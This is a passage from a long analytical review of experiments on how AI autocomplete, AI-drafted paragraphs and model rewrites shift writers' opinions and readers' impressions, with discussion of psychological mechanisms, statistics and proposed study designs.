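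Everyone then gave their opinion on a scale from 1 to 5, in a survey with unrelated questions to disguise its purpose. People who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than those who had written alone. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the group moved one step along the scale, or that one person in eight moved from one end to the other. If the standard deviation was 1.25 points, which would be typical for a divisive question, the effect size would be about 0.4, roughly twice that of the 2023 experiment. The topic, the model and the scale all differed between the two studies, so it is hard to say what would explain the difference.

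The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant, so learning good arguments for testing cannot fully explain the assistant's influence. The comparison does not show which feature of the assistant made the difference, because the groups differed in several ways. The assistant's suggestions appeared while people were writing and responded to what each person had just typed. They were also shown as grey text at the cursor, which is harder to ignore than a list. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the psychological mechanism.

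Roughly 30% of participants accepted no suggestions, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Other accounts are more ambiguous. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point, "including those who did not accept any". This could mean that the people who accepted nothing also shifted, or only that the average includes them. If they had not moved, the other 70% would have had to move about 0.7 points for the average to be half a point.

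In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing would have started out more sceptical of testing than the control group, and comparing the two groups would understate how far their views had moved. A shift among them would therefore be fairly convincing evidence that reading suggestions is enough to change people's views.

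The second experiment extended the method to issues that divide American parties. According to Dolan, 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. According to a Cornell University press release in Neuroscience News, *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the suggestions now came from GPT-4 and took the liberal side on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and the conservative side on felon voting and fracking. Science News reports that when a participant answering the death penalty question typed "In my view," the assistant continued that the penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld capital punishment, so the assistant presented one side of a legal dispute as settled.

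The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could measure how far each person moved. Opinions shifted towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not shift. The release describes an effect across topics and political leanings. Including suggestions from both sides was useful because, if only liberal suggestions had worked, better arguments on that side could have been the reason.

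### Warnings before and after writing

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also tried to prevent the shift. They warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. The researchers expected this to help because similar measures have had some success against misinformation, but neither measure reduced the shift.

How much this rules out depends on the number of people in each group. Suppose the researchers had split the 1,097 participants evenly between writing alone, writing with the assistant, writing with a prior warning and writing with a later explanation. Each group would have about 274 people. If individual changes in opinion had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be

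$$1.96 \times 1 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{274} + \frac{1}{274}} \approx 0.17 \text{ points}$$

An experiment of that size could show that a warning does not eliminate a half-point shift, but it could easily fail to detect a reduction from 0.5 points to 0.4.

The wording of the warning also matters, and accounts of it differ. Naaman describes telling people that the AI would be biased. Science News compares the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, while Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* describes a warning about possible misinformation. None of these accounts describes a warning that named the assistant's side. A general caution gives a writer little to act on, whereas someone who knew that the assistant would argue for fracking could watch for that. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that warnings might need to appear in the moment,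 next to the biased suggestions.

Another experiment suggests that telling people about a model can at least change how much of its text they use. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, had 149 Indians and Americans write two short texts each with GPT-4o autocomplete. Before writing, some saw a bar chart of "the AI's values", such as the importance of family, work and religion, based on the model's answers to 15 questions from an international values survey. The assistant wrote 24% of the final text in the group that saw the chart and answered questions about their own values only after writing, compared with 36% among people who saw no chart.

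This result is fragile. Two other versions of the chart, which people saw after answering questions about their own values, did not significantly reduce the assistant's share. The statistical test also treated each person's two texts as if different people had written them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. If the assistant's shares of a person's two texts correlated at about 0.4 or more, the difference would no longer pass the threshold the researchers had set. Gao and colleagues also did not measure attitude shifts. If reading suggestions is enough to shift writers' opinions, as the 2026 experiments suggest, accepting less text may not prevent the shift.

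Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help. This precaution seems sensible, but the experiments did not test it.

### Engineered bias, paid writers and prior opinions

How far the results apply to ordinary products depends partly on how one-sided those products are. The assistant that Jakesch and colleagues built took the intended side in 86% of its full sentences. Some chatbots are nearly as one-sided on political questions without being instructed to take a side. In the Washington Post's test, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments.

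Autocomplete is a different task, however, because a suggestion has to continue what the writer has already typed. GPT-3 tended to follow the writer's opinion until the researchers added their second hidden instruction. An ordinary assistant that behaved the same way would show its own lean mainly at the start of a text, or when the writer had not yet taken a side. After that, it would mostly help people argue for what they already believed. Current models may behave differently. Companies could also bias an assistant on purpose, which Naaman calls "a very plausible scenario" in the release.

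The participants also differ from most people who draft with AI, though random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair. In the 2023 experiment, six in ten leaned liberal and 57% had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants earned $1.50 for a task of about six minutes on a subject they had not chosen. Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, point out that paid participants have less reason than ordinary users to check that a suggestion expresses what they mean, which could exaggerate the influence of longer suggestions. A lawyer who has to defend a memo, or an official who has to sign one, would probably read more carefully.

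Participants may also guess what an experiment is about and give the answer they think the researchers want. When Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they thought the purpose was, about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. If 35% of that group would have called social media good anyway, the remaining 65% make up about 9% of all participants. Even if all of them had changed their answer to please the researchers, the rise would have been about 9 percentage points, slightly less than the 10 observed. It is also hard to believe that all of them did so, particularly as most participants did not think the assistant was biased. The warnings provide some further reassurance, because telling people about the bias draws attention to the purpose of the experiment, yet the shift stayed about the same.

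A more specific weakness of the 2023 experiment is that it asked participants only at the end what they had thought before the discussion. The researchers did not want to ask before the task because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. But the assistant influenced these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people it had persuaded probably remembered having agreed with it all along.

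This weakens the comparisons between people who agreed with the assistant and people who didn't, including the finding that those who agreed accepted more suggestions. It does not undermine the main result, which compares randomly assigned groups and does not rely on information about prior opinions. It also suggests that asking people whether AI has changed their minds will underestimate its influence. The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues avoids the problem because participants had recorded their opinions weeks earlier and were unlikely to remember their exact answers.

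All three experiments measured opinions shortly after a single writing task, so they can't show how long a shift lasts. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was "likely transient".

### Independent studies and null results

Four of the 2026 article's six authors, Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman, also worked on the 2023 experiment, and the other two, Williams-Ceci and Kadoma, are doctoral students at Naaman's university, so the 2026 experiments are not an independent replication. They repeat the finding with other models and topics, which makes a fluke unlikely, but no independent team appears to have replicated the attitude shift with biased autocomplete. Independent researchers have mostly tested whether a bias reaches the text, with mixed results.

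Baumler and Daumé used the kind of single-word suggestions that phone keyboards offer. In their experiment, 414 people wrote short stories on their phones from an opening line such as "I went to the doctor yesterday." Some had no suggestions. For the others, the researchers instructed a model to suggest words that fitted gender stereotypes in some stories and words that went against them in others. The table shows how many male characters people wrote for every female one:

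| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions of a man | Suggestions of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |

Suggestions of a man had no statistically significant effect on any of these characters, not even the president, where the ratio more than doubled. Women were so rare in the president stories that a few more or fewer would change the ratio a lot. Suggestions of a woman made a difference, but people overrode them more often, and men still outnumbered women in every row.

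The null result probably arose because most people wrote about men without any prompting, which left little room for change. If the same holds for politics, a left-leaning assistant would change little in a left-leaning writer's text. It would have more room to change a conservative's text, but the writer would also resist it more. Stereotypes about a fictional character differ from opinions on policy, though, and single words convey less of an argument than whole sentences. Baumler and Daumé cite an independent study by Dhillon and colleagues, which found that suggestions, especially paragraph-long ones, influenced the opinions people expressed.

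Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with a chatbot in *Contaminated Collaboration*. They asked 123 students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate, using biographies that were identical except for the name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some used a chatbot with neutral instructions, and some used one with hidden instructions to follow gender stereotypes. The researchers measured the share of sentences that described independence or achievement. This share was 12 percentage points higher in plans for men than in plans for women when students wrote alone. The gap was 24 points with the biased chatbot and 3 points with the neutral one.

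The neutral chatbot's result suggests that an assistant can reduce a bias writers already have, although each group had only about 20 plans for each sex. An experiment benefits from including a neutral assistant as well as a group that writes alone. Without the neutral chatbot, Hossain and colleagues would have seen only that the biased one doubled the gap, and would have missed that different instructions could nearly close it.

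In 2023, Wambsganss and colleagues studied students who wrote peer reviews in German with AI suggestions and found no significant gender bias in the students' text. The suggestions had no measurable bias either, so the experiment is not evidence that writers resist biased suggestions. It does show that a writing assistant built on a language model doesn't necessarily put a bias into people's text. To predict a product's political influence, researchers therefore need to measure the lean of its actual suggestions, and an audit of the same model's answers to questions may be a poor substitute.

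## How suggestions change the writer's thinking

The autocomplete experiments compared people's texts and opinions at the end of a task, so they show little about what happened while people were writing. Bhat and colleagues studied that process by interviewing 19 people from the US and UK, each of whom had just written a post about social media with a one-sided assistant. They also analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions, 829 of them with an assistant.

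### Replaying the writing session

Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and used a replay of the participant's session that showed every suggestion. The interviewer paused the replay at key moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the participant had been thinking. Bhat and colleagues used the answers to build a three-stage model, which they call reactive writing.

Suggestions first affect writers' thinking by capturing their attention. People often pause to work out what to say next, and in the editor studied, a pause brought up a suggestion. One participant, a trained writer, described the result: "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

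In the next stage, agreement-governed inclusion, the writer decides whether to keep the text. Many participants kept a sentence if they broadly agreed with it, or if it didn't contradict what they wanted to say. This standard is easy to meet, because most people would agree with many more statements about social media than they would think of on their own. Judging a sentence also took less effort than composing one, and several participants admired the suggested prose.

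In the last stage, post-hoc personalization, writers shorten the text, change words and add examples from their own lives, but usually keep the main idea.

One participant, P15, had planned to write "more on the positives" of social media. The assistant suggested critical sentences about fake news, mental health and harassment, which P15 had not intended to discuss. P15 accepted some of them because they "weren't wrong", but felt that using them word for word would be copying, and so rewrote them with "the same ideas, but just written differently". The post became more critical than P15 had planned.

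Rejecting suggestions did not always prevent this. Another participant, P5, disliked the assistant's positive suggestions and wrote against them, so the assistant still influenced what the post was about. Participants nevertheless felt in control. One said they had rejected some suggestions and so had not been influenced.

These accounts are plausible, but people's memories of their own thoughts are unreliable even with a replay. Some questions were also leading, such as "What did this suggestion make you think?", which implies that the suggestion had an effect.

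### Topics in the suggestions and in the posts

The logs provide a check that doesn't depend on memory. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without one. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues simulated when suggestions would have appeared for the people who wrote alone, and estimated that they would have been on screen for 72 seconds. The difference of about 40 seconds is a rough minimum for the time people spent evaluating suggestions.

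The researchers then used language models to sort the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics, such as privacy, loneliness and global connectivity. Several regressions related the topics that the assistant suggested to the topics that people wrote about:

| Relationship | All text in the post | Text the writer typed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a topic's share of the post when its share of suggestions is 10 points higher | 6.4 points | 2.4 points |
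| Additional words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about a topic after at least one suggestion about it | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |

If a topic would otherwise appear in 20% of posts, the odds in the last row would raise that to about 50% for all text and 29% for text the writer typed. The right-hand column leaves out text that people accepted from the assistant, so the increase there suggests that people also wrote more about a topic in their own words after seeing it in a suggestion.

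However, the logs come from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so they aren't an independent replication of it. It is also hard to separate cause from effect in the regressions, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had typed. Suppose someone who already plans to discuss bullying types "Teenagers can be cruel online" and pauses. The assistant suggests a sentence about bullying, and the writer adds another on the same topic. The regression links the writer's words to the suggestion, although the topic was the writer's idea. It even includes words typed before the suggestion appeared, because the researchers added up text and suggestions over the whole session. They could reduce this problem by counting only words typed after the first suggestion on a topic and leaving out topics the writer had raised first.

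Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connectivity. Suggestions that only followed the writer could not produce these differences. The researchers discarded incomplete and unusual sessions, which removed about 17% of the sessions with an assistant but only 9% of the others, so the groups are no longer perfectly comparable. Still, the assistants almost certainly changed what people wrote about. The effect on the words people typed themselves is less certain, and the estimate of 1.95 words per suggestion is probably too high.

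Bhat and colleagues did not test whether people who used more of the suggested topics changed their opinions more. Explaining the attitude shift also requires explaining how the text could change the writer's beliefs, and psychologists have several theories about this.

### Four explanations for the attitude shift

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions contain arguments the writer had not considered. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues played American soldiers a radio talk arguing that the war with Japan would be long. Soldiers who heard it expected a longer war than those who did not. Writers may find an assistant's arguments credible, too. In the 2023 experiment, even among participants who disagreed with the assistant, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise.

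Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information fully explains the assistant's influence, because it affected people's posts from the first sentence onwards, whereas arguments should persuade people gradually. This objection is weak because the assistant can suggest a good argument before the writer finishes the first sentence, and the pattern is in what people wrote, not what they believed at each point.

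Another explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which people can relieve by changing the belief. In a 1959 study, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do dull tasks, then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. The students who received $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who received $20 did. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was enough to justify the lie but $1 was not, so the students paid $1 eased their discomfort by changing their opinion of the tasks. Similarly, a supporter of the death penalty who accepts an AI suggestion arguing against it might become less supportive.

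Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people with no strong opinion work out what they think as an observer would, by looking at what they have done. This doesn't require any discomfort. In 1967, Bem described the peg-turning experiment to outsiders and asked them to guess how much a student had enjoyed the tasks. They guessed that a student paid $1 had enjoyed them more than one paid $20. Similarly, a writer who rereads their own post full of complaints about social media may conclude that they must be quite critical of it.

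The last explanation is biased scanning, in which people search their minds for arguments on one side and then form an opinion from what they find. In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King had students take turns giving a talk from a prepared outline while others listened. On two of the three topics, speakers moved further towards the talk's position than listeners did. Janis and King thought the speakers had convinced themselves with arguments and examples they came up with while improvising. Participants in the interviews did something similar when they supported a suggestion with stories from their own lives.

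In *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, Greenwald (1969) found that expecting to argue for a position may shift people's opinions towards it, even if they write nothing. Fifty students learned that they would have to write an essay arguing for either a general or a specialised college education, regardless of their own view. They first judged ten arguments, five for each side. Students who expected to defend their own view mostly favoured the arguments for it, while those who expected to oppose it accepted about as many from each side. Greenwald then asked for their opinions before anyone had written an essay. On a scale from 0 to 20, where higher scores favour specialised education, students who expected to argue for it averaged 12.0, while those who expected to argue for general education averaged 9.4.

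All the students had read the same arguments, and none had written an essay from which to infer their own opinion, so neither new information nor self-perception can explain the shift. The experiment was small and its effect on opinions was only modestly significant, though an earlier version with 66 students had a similar result. Greenwald also objected to the name "biased scanning", because students preparing to argue against their own view judged the arguments more evenly than the others did.

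### A large test of cognitive dissonance

Dissonance theory predicts that people who freely choose to write against their own view will change it more than people who are told to, because an order gives them a good excuse. Self-perception theory predicts the same, because an essay written on orders is poor evidence of what its writer thinks. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories. Some students were reminded that they were free to refuse, then wrote in favour of an unpopular policy, usually higher tuition fees. Others were told to write the same essay, and the rest wrote about something neutral.

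Students who argued for the policy came to favour it more than those who wrote the neutral essay, but having a choice made no significant difference. The two groups that argued for the policy had 1,891 and 1,725 students, so the margin of error on the difference between them is about 0.07 standard deviations, ignoring variation between laboratories. Two meta-analyses of earlier studies had put the typical effect of having a choice at 0.51 and 0.81.

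Willem Sleegers, one of the researchers, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the difference from the neutral essay "tends to support the core hypothesis" of dissonance theory. The difference also fits biased scanning at least as well, because anyone who writes an essay for higher fees has to think of reasons for them, whether or not the task was optional. The lack of an effect of choice is a problem for both dissonance and self-perception, but it doesn't refute either, since students who followed an instruction may still have felt some discomfort or believed they could have refused.

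### Comparing the predictions with the results

Williams-Ceci named dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning to Dolan as possible mechanisms for the shift in the 2026 experiments. Together with new information, they make different predictions about four cases:

| Explanation | People who accept no suggestions | A fixed list of the same arguments | Warnings about bias | People with firm views |
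|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information | Shift | Same shift as with the assistant | Smaller shift | Small shift |
| Dissonance | Little or no shift | Smaller shift | Smaller shift | Large shift if they write against their view |
| Self-perception | Shift only if their own words lean towards the assistant's side | Smaller shift | Smaller shift | Small shift |
| Biased scanning | Shift | Smaller shift | Little difference | Small shift |
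| **Result so far** | Probably a shift | Smaller shift | No detectable difference | Unclear |

The shift in opinion among people who accepted no suggestions is the hardest to explain by dissonance, because someone who rejects every suggestion and types their own thoughts has little to feel uncomfortable about. Self-perception could still explain it, because these people did write an essay. If the suggestions influenced their choice of topics, as seems likely from the logs, their own words could have leaned towards the assistant's side, and they could have inferred their opinion from those words.

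The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, which is evidence against new information as the explanation, unless people only skimmed the list. Biased scanning explains the difference more directly, because people saw the list once, before writing, while the suggestions showed them one side's arguments again at each pause.

Warnings should weaken the other three effects. People tend to discount arguments from a source they know to be biased. Someone who learns that the software was steering their essay can also blame it for the content, and has a reason not to treat the essay as evidence of their own opinion. A warning should do less to reduce biased scanning, because knowing that an assistant is biased towards fracking doesn't bring the arguments against fracking to mind. Biased scanning therefore best explains why the warnings failed, although the experiment could have missed a modest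 reduction.

There is little evidence about people with firm views. Opinions on the death penalty shifted in the 2026 experiment, but the change in the average could have come from undecided people. Greenwald suspected that open-mindedness towards the other side's arguments might not extend to familiar issues, on which people already have their objections ready. *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* found that improvised role playing changed attitudes more than passive exposure to arguments did, but only on a high-importance issue. People can care about an issue without having made up their minds, so this doesn't settle what happens to firm views.

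Overall, biased scanning fits the results best, though new information probably explains some of them too. It fits partly because its predictions are rather loose. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure or change which arguments come to writers' minds.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could remove one possible cause at a time. In every group, half the people would get an assistant that favours a policy and half would get one that opposes it. The gap in opinion between the halves would then measure the assistant's influence. Researchers would ask people weeks earlier what they thought of the policy and how sure they were. One group would write with the assistant as usual, and four others would do so with a single change:

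- Before writing, people read a balanced list that includes every argument either assistant will use. If the gap comes from new information, it should nearly disappear.
- People see the suggestions while planning, and the software ends the task before they type anything. Any gap that remains can't come from dissonance or self-perception about their own text.
- People hear that the screen's colours make some users tense. In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper found that students did not change their opinion after writing against it if they could blame their discomfort on a pill. Only dissonance predicts a smaller gap here.
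- After writing, people list three arguments for each side before giving their opinion. If the gap comes from biased scanning, it should shrink, and the lists would also show which arguments come to mind easily.

Another group could write down their own position before seeing any suggestions, a precaution that Naaman described to Science News. In *Borrowed or kept*, software enforced a similar rule by hiding the AI until people had submitted a position and an outline of three to five points. Self-perception and biased scanning both predict that this would help, so adding the group would do little to distinguish between the two explanations, but it would test a precaution that people can easily take.

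The experiment would have to be large. Suppose each assistant moves opinions by half a point, as in the 2026 experiments, so that the usual gap is 1 point, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of *δ* points in the gap, each half of each group needs about

$$n = 4 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{1^2}{\delta^2}$$

people. Detecting a gap that halves (*δ* = 0.5) takes about 125 people in each half, or 1,250 across the five main groups. Detecting a reduction of a quarter takes about 5,000, more than four times as many people as took part in the experiment with the warnings.

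## Experiments in which AI writes the whole draft

People using autocomplete still write much of the text themselves, but someone who asks a chatbot for a whole draft only has to check it. Any distortion they miss appears under their name. Röttger and colleagues tested this kind of drafting in five studies. In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults wrote opinion paragraphs and edited AI-generated ones.

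### Two paragraphs from every writer

Each writer received three propositions, drawn at random from 100 on mainstream British issues such as mandatory Covid-19 vaccination. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on only the rating, only the bullet points or only the writer's paragraph. The writers edited the AI paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. Finally, they chose which of the two paragraphs they would use to explain their opinion to someone.

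Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs. Most of the edits were small, and the typical edited paragraph scored 0.96 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical text. Writers preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI's to save effort. In about half the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words did.

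Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. The main comparison leaves out cases where the writer preferred their own paragraph, because those AI drafts would probably never reach a reader. Readers of the AI-assisted paragraphs rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the writers 7.8 points more confident. They also rated these paragraphs about 23 points more informative and 9 points clearer. The writers seemed friendlier and less angry, and readers were much more likely to take them for well-educated native speakers of English.

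The three models changed readers' impressions by almost the same amount on average, so switching from one to another would not have helped much. What the writer gave the model made more difference:

| What the model received | Average change in readers' ratings, in points |
|---|---|
| Rating only | 10.2 |
| Bullet points | 9.8 |
| Full paragraph, with a request to improve it | 5.9 |
| Full paragraph, with a request to rewrite it | 4.5 |

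These figures are averages over 20 scales, some of which measure welcome changes such as greater clarity, so they don't show how much of the extremity remained when the model only improved a paragraph. But readers' impressions of a writer evidently change less when the writer drafts the text first and asks for help afterwards.

One objection is that the writer's own paragraph may be a poor record of what they think. A person who strongly supports a policy but writes awkwardly could look lukewarm, and a model that made them seem more extreme would be correcting that impression. Röttger and colleagues tested this by comparing readers' impressions with what writers had reported about themselves, such as how confident they were. AI assistance made readers' impressions less accurate overall, though it could still have corrected them for some writers.

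### Why editing is a weak safeguard

Most writers did not want AI to make their politics seem more extreme. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average acceptance of this was 35, compared with about 81 for making their writing clearer. Yet most of them approved paragraphs that made their politics seem more extreme.

The writers may not have noticed the shift of 4.5 points, because it is an average over thousands of paragraphs and no single paragraph need look wrong. If a writer moderately supports a policy and the draft leaves out the writer's reservations, the writer may still agree with every sentence. In interviews by Bhat and colleagues, many participants kept suggestions because they agreed with them.

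In a second study, with 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues tested warnings. Before editing the AI paragraph, and again before choosing between the two, some writers had to click through a notice that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. Others saw a notice about clarity and relevance, or one that covered all four effects. None of the notices significantly changed how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it. Warnings also failed in the autocomplete experiments, but the notice about political opinions was apparently more specific than those warnings because it named the direction of the distortion.

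The study could have missed a modest effect, though. About 170 writers saw no notice and 154 saw the one about extreme opinions, and each made three choices. Even if all the choices were independent, the margin of error on the difference in preference would be about 6 percentage points. The notice also described a general tendency, and writers had to look for it in the paragraph themselves. Highlighting the sentences where the draft went further than the writer's bullet points might work better.

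As with autocomplete, real users may be more careful than paid participants. But these participants had just written out their own view in full and could compare the draft with it, which most people who ask for a draft cannot do.

### Choosing a less extreme draft

A third study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, tested two ways the software might correct the distortion if writers don't. The models worked only from bullet points, the input for which the polarising effect had been largest. Without either remedy, the effect was 7.4 points.

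The simpler remedy was a 113-word addition to the model's instructions, which explained the effect and told the model to preserve the writer's stance. The effect with this addition was 6.2 points, which was not statistically different from the effect without it, so the addition helped little or not at all.

The other remedy, reranking, had the model write ten drafts and used two trained scorers to choose among them. Röttger and colleagues trained the scorers on readers' ratings from the main study. One predicts what stance readers will see in an AI draft. The other reads the writer's bullet points and predicts what stance readers would have seen in the writer's own paragraph. The software then compares how far each prediction is from the midpoint of the scale:

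$$\delta = |s_{\text{draft}} - 50| - |s_{\text{own}} - 50|$$

A positive *δ* means the draft looks more extreme than the writer's own text would, and a negative *δ* means it looks more moderate. The software multiplies the size of *δ* by 0.688 if it is positive and by 0.448 if it is negative, then picks the draft with the lowest result. The weights are the shares of writers who objected to each kind of distortion. Suppose the writer's own paragraph would score 70 for how extreme it looks. A draft at 78 gets a penalty of 0.688 × 8 ≈ 5.5, and a draft at 60 gets 0.448 × 10 ≈ 4.5, so the software picks the draft at 60 even though it is further from 70.

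Reranking reduced the polarising effect by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. But writers preferred the AI paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

Röttger and colleagues attribute this drawback to how readers form impressions. Paragraphs that seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52). A sentence such as "The government should ban this" is firmer, plainer and more extreme than one that begins "On balance, I suspect". A scorer that avoids extreme drafts will therefore often choose more hedged ones, and writers lose some of the confidence and clarity they liked. Reranking shrank the gains in both by about 27%. Across all the scales, the more closely a quality was correlated with extremity, the more reranking reduced it.

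Preference may also have dropped because a model that has to produce several different drafts writes some that are worse than its usual single answer, and the scorers did not measure quality. Giving another group one of the ten drafts at random would show how much of the drop came from this. A draft can be clear without being extreme, so a scorer trained to favor drafts that are both clear and faithful to the user's stance might lose fewer users. Until someone builds one, a company that introduced reranking would be giving its customers drafts they like less.

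### Effects on trust and persuasion

The last two studies tested whether the changed impressions affect what readers do and believe. Both used 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main study, with each pair by the same writer on the same proposition. These were the 200 pairs in which AI had changed readers' impressions most and the 200 in which it had changed them least.

In the trust study, 802 readers each received 20p of real money per paragraph and could send any part of it to the author. They were told to expect that the author would receive three times the amount sent and could choose how much to return, so sending money made sense only if the author seemed trustworthy. Readers sent more to authors whose paragraphs were AI-assisted, and the difference was larger for the high-distortion pairs.

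In the persuasion study, 7,996 readers gave their opinion on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them further towards the position in the text than the same writers' own paragraphs did, and again the advantage grew with distortion. This gives writers a reason to accept the distortion even if they dislike it in principle.

These results don't establish that the distortion itself caused the larger effects. Röttger and colleagues selected the pairs by the gap between the two paragraphs, and a gap can be large because the writer's own paragraph was thin or confusing. In that case, a competent AI version would win more trust and persuade more people because it was better written. To separate the causes, researchers could have a model improve the clarity of the same paragraph with and without making its opinion more extreme.

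### A push outwards and a push to one side

These experiments did not measure whether drafting with AI changed the writers' own opinions, because writers rated their agreement with each proposition only before they saw the AI paragraph. Approving a text more extreme than one's own view could plausibly make that view more extreme, as self-perception theory predicts. Writing their own paragraph first may have protected these writers from that effect.

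The polarising effect also differs from a political lean. Suppose two people have stances of 30 and 70 on a scale where higher numbers are further right. If AI makes them look like 25 and 75, each seems 5 points more extreme, but their average is still 50. If it makes them look like 20 and 70, they again seem 5 points more extreme on average, but their average stance has moved 5 points to the left. The 4.5-point figure is compatible with either pattern. Reranking also doesn't distinguish left from right, because its formula gives a draft at 30 a perfect score for a writer at 70.

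Röttger and colleagues mainly report results on extremity, without separating left from right. Other researchers could compare the two sides, because the data are public and equal numbers of the propositions align with left-wing and right-wing views. IssueBench gives some reason to expect a difference, because models in that study were less likely to write purely negative texts about causes they supported by default. If they do the same for individual writers, AI would make supporters of such a cause look more extreme than opponents.

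### Posts that models rewrote

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) did measure direction. They gave nine language models short Twitter posts and single-sentence arguments from the web on 13 contested topics, and asked for improved posts that preserved the original's voice and meaning. LinkedIn offered its users a similar tool for more than two years.

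The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by how closely it resembled human-written texts on each side. They compared each original with its rewritten version and left out versions that had switched sides, since a user would probably notice those. The remaining versions still shifted in consistent directions, which were mostly the same for models from different companies. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), the models shifted texts in favour of gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

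The pattern is not simply partisan, although most of that list sounds left-leaning. Google's Gemma 3 made the Twitter posts more favourable on every topic except atheism, and the topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A general habit of making text more positive could explain this. It could also explain the exception if the posts against atheism were mostly warm religious messages, because friendlier posts would then resemble them more. But Tsirtsis and colleagues showed that their scores respond to political views. When they gave the models a more conservative outlook, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed, so tone probably doesn't explain everything.

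The models' own opinions correlated only moderately with their edits (0.41). The models expressed positive opinions about atheism but edited posts against it. An audit of a chatbot's answers can therefore give a wrong impression of how it edits.

No human writer reviewed these posts, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift people would remove. The results of Röttger and colleagues suggest that people would remove little of it.

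Small shifts could add up if people form their opinions partly from one another's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled this with a population in which everyone repeatedly averages their original opinion, with weight *λ*, and the opinions they see in other people's posts, with weight 1 − *λ*. AI edits every post, keeping a share *m* of the poster's opinion and replacing the rest with a fixed opinion of its own. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, the eventual shift in average opinion is

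$$\text{long-run shift} = \frac{1 - \lambda}{\lambda + (1 - \lambda)(1 - m)} \times \text{shift from a single edit}$$

With *λ* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9. If people were more stubborn (*λ* = 0.6), the multiplier would be 0.4 / 0.64, or about 0.6, and the network would dampen the bias. In simulations on real social networks in which 60% of users edited their posts with AI, the shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the initial bias. These multipliers depend on the assumption that readers take every post at face value and keep adjusting to what they see. They show that a small bias could grow, but they are not a forecast.

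### Drafts that avoid taking a side

A smaller experiment seems to contradict the finding that AI makes people look more opinionated. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini, and about half of those 55 let it write much of the text. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without AI. A rise from 30% to about 51%, for example, would be an increase of that size. Heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as people without AI were.

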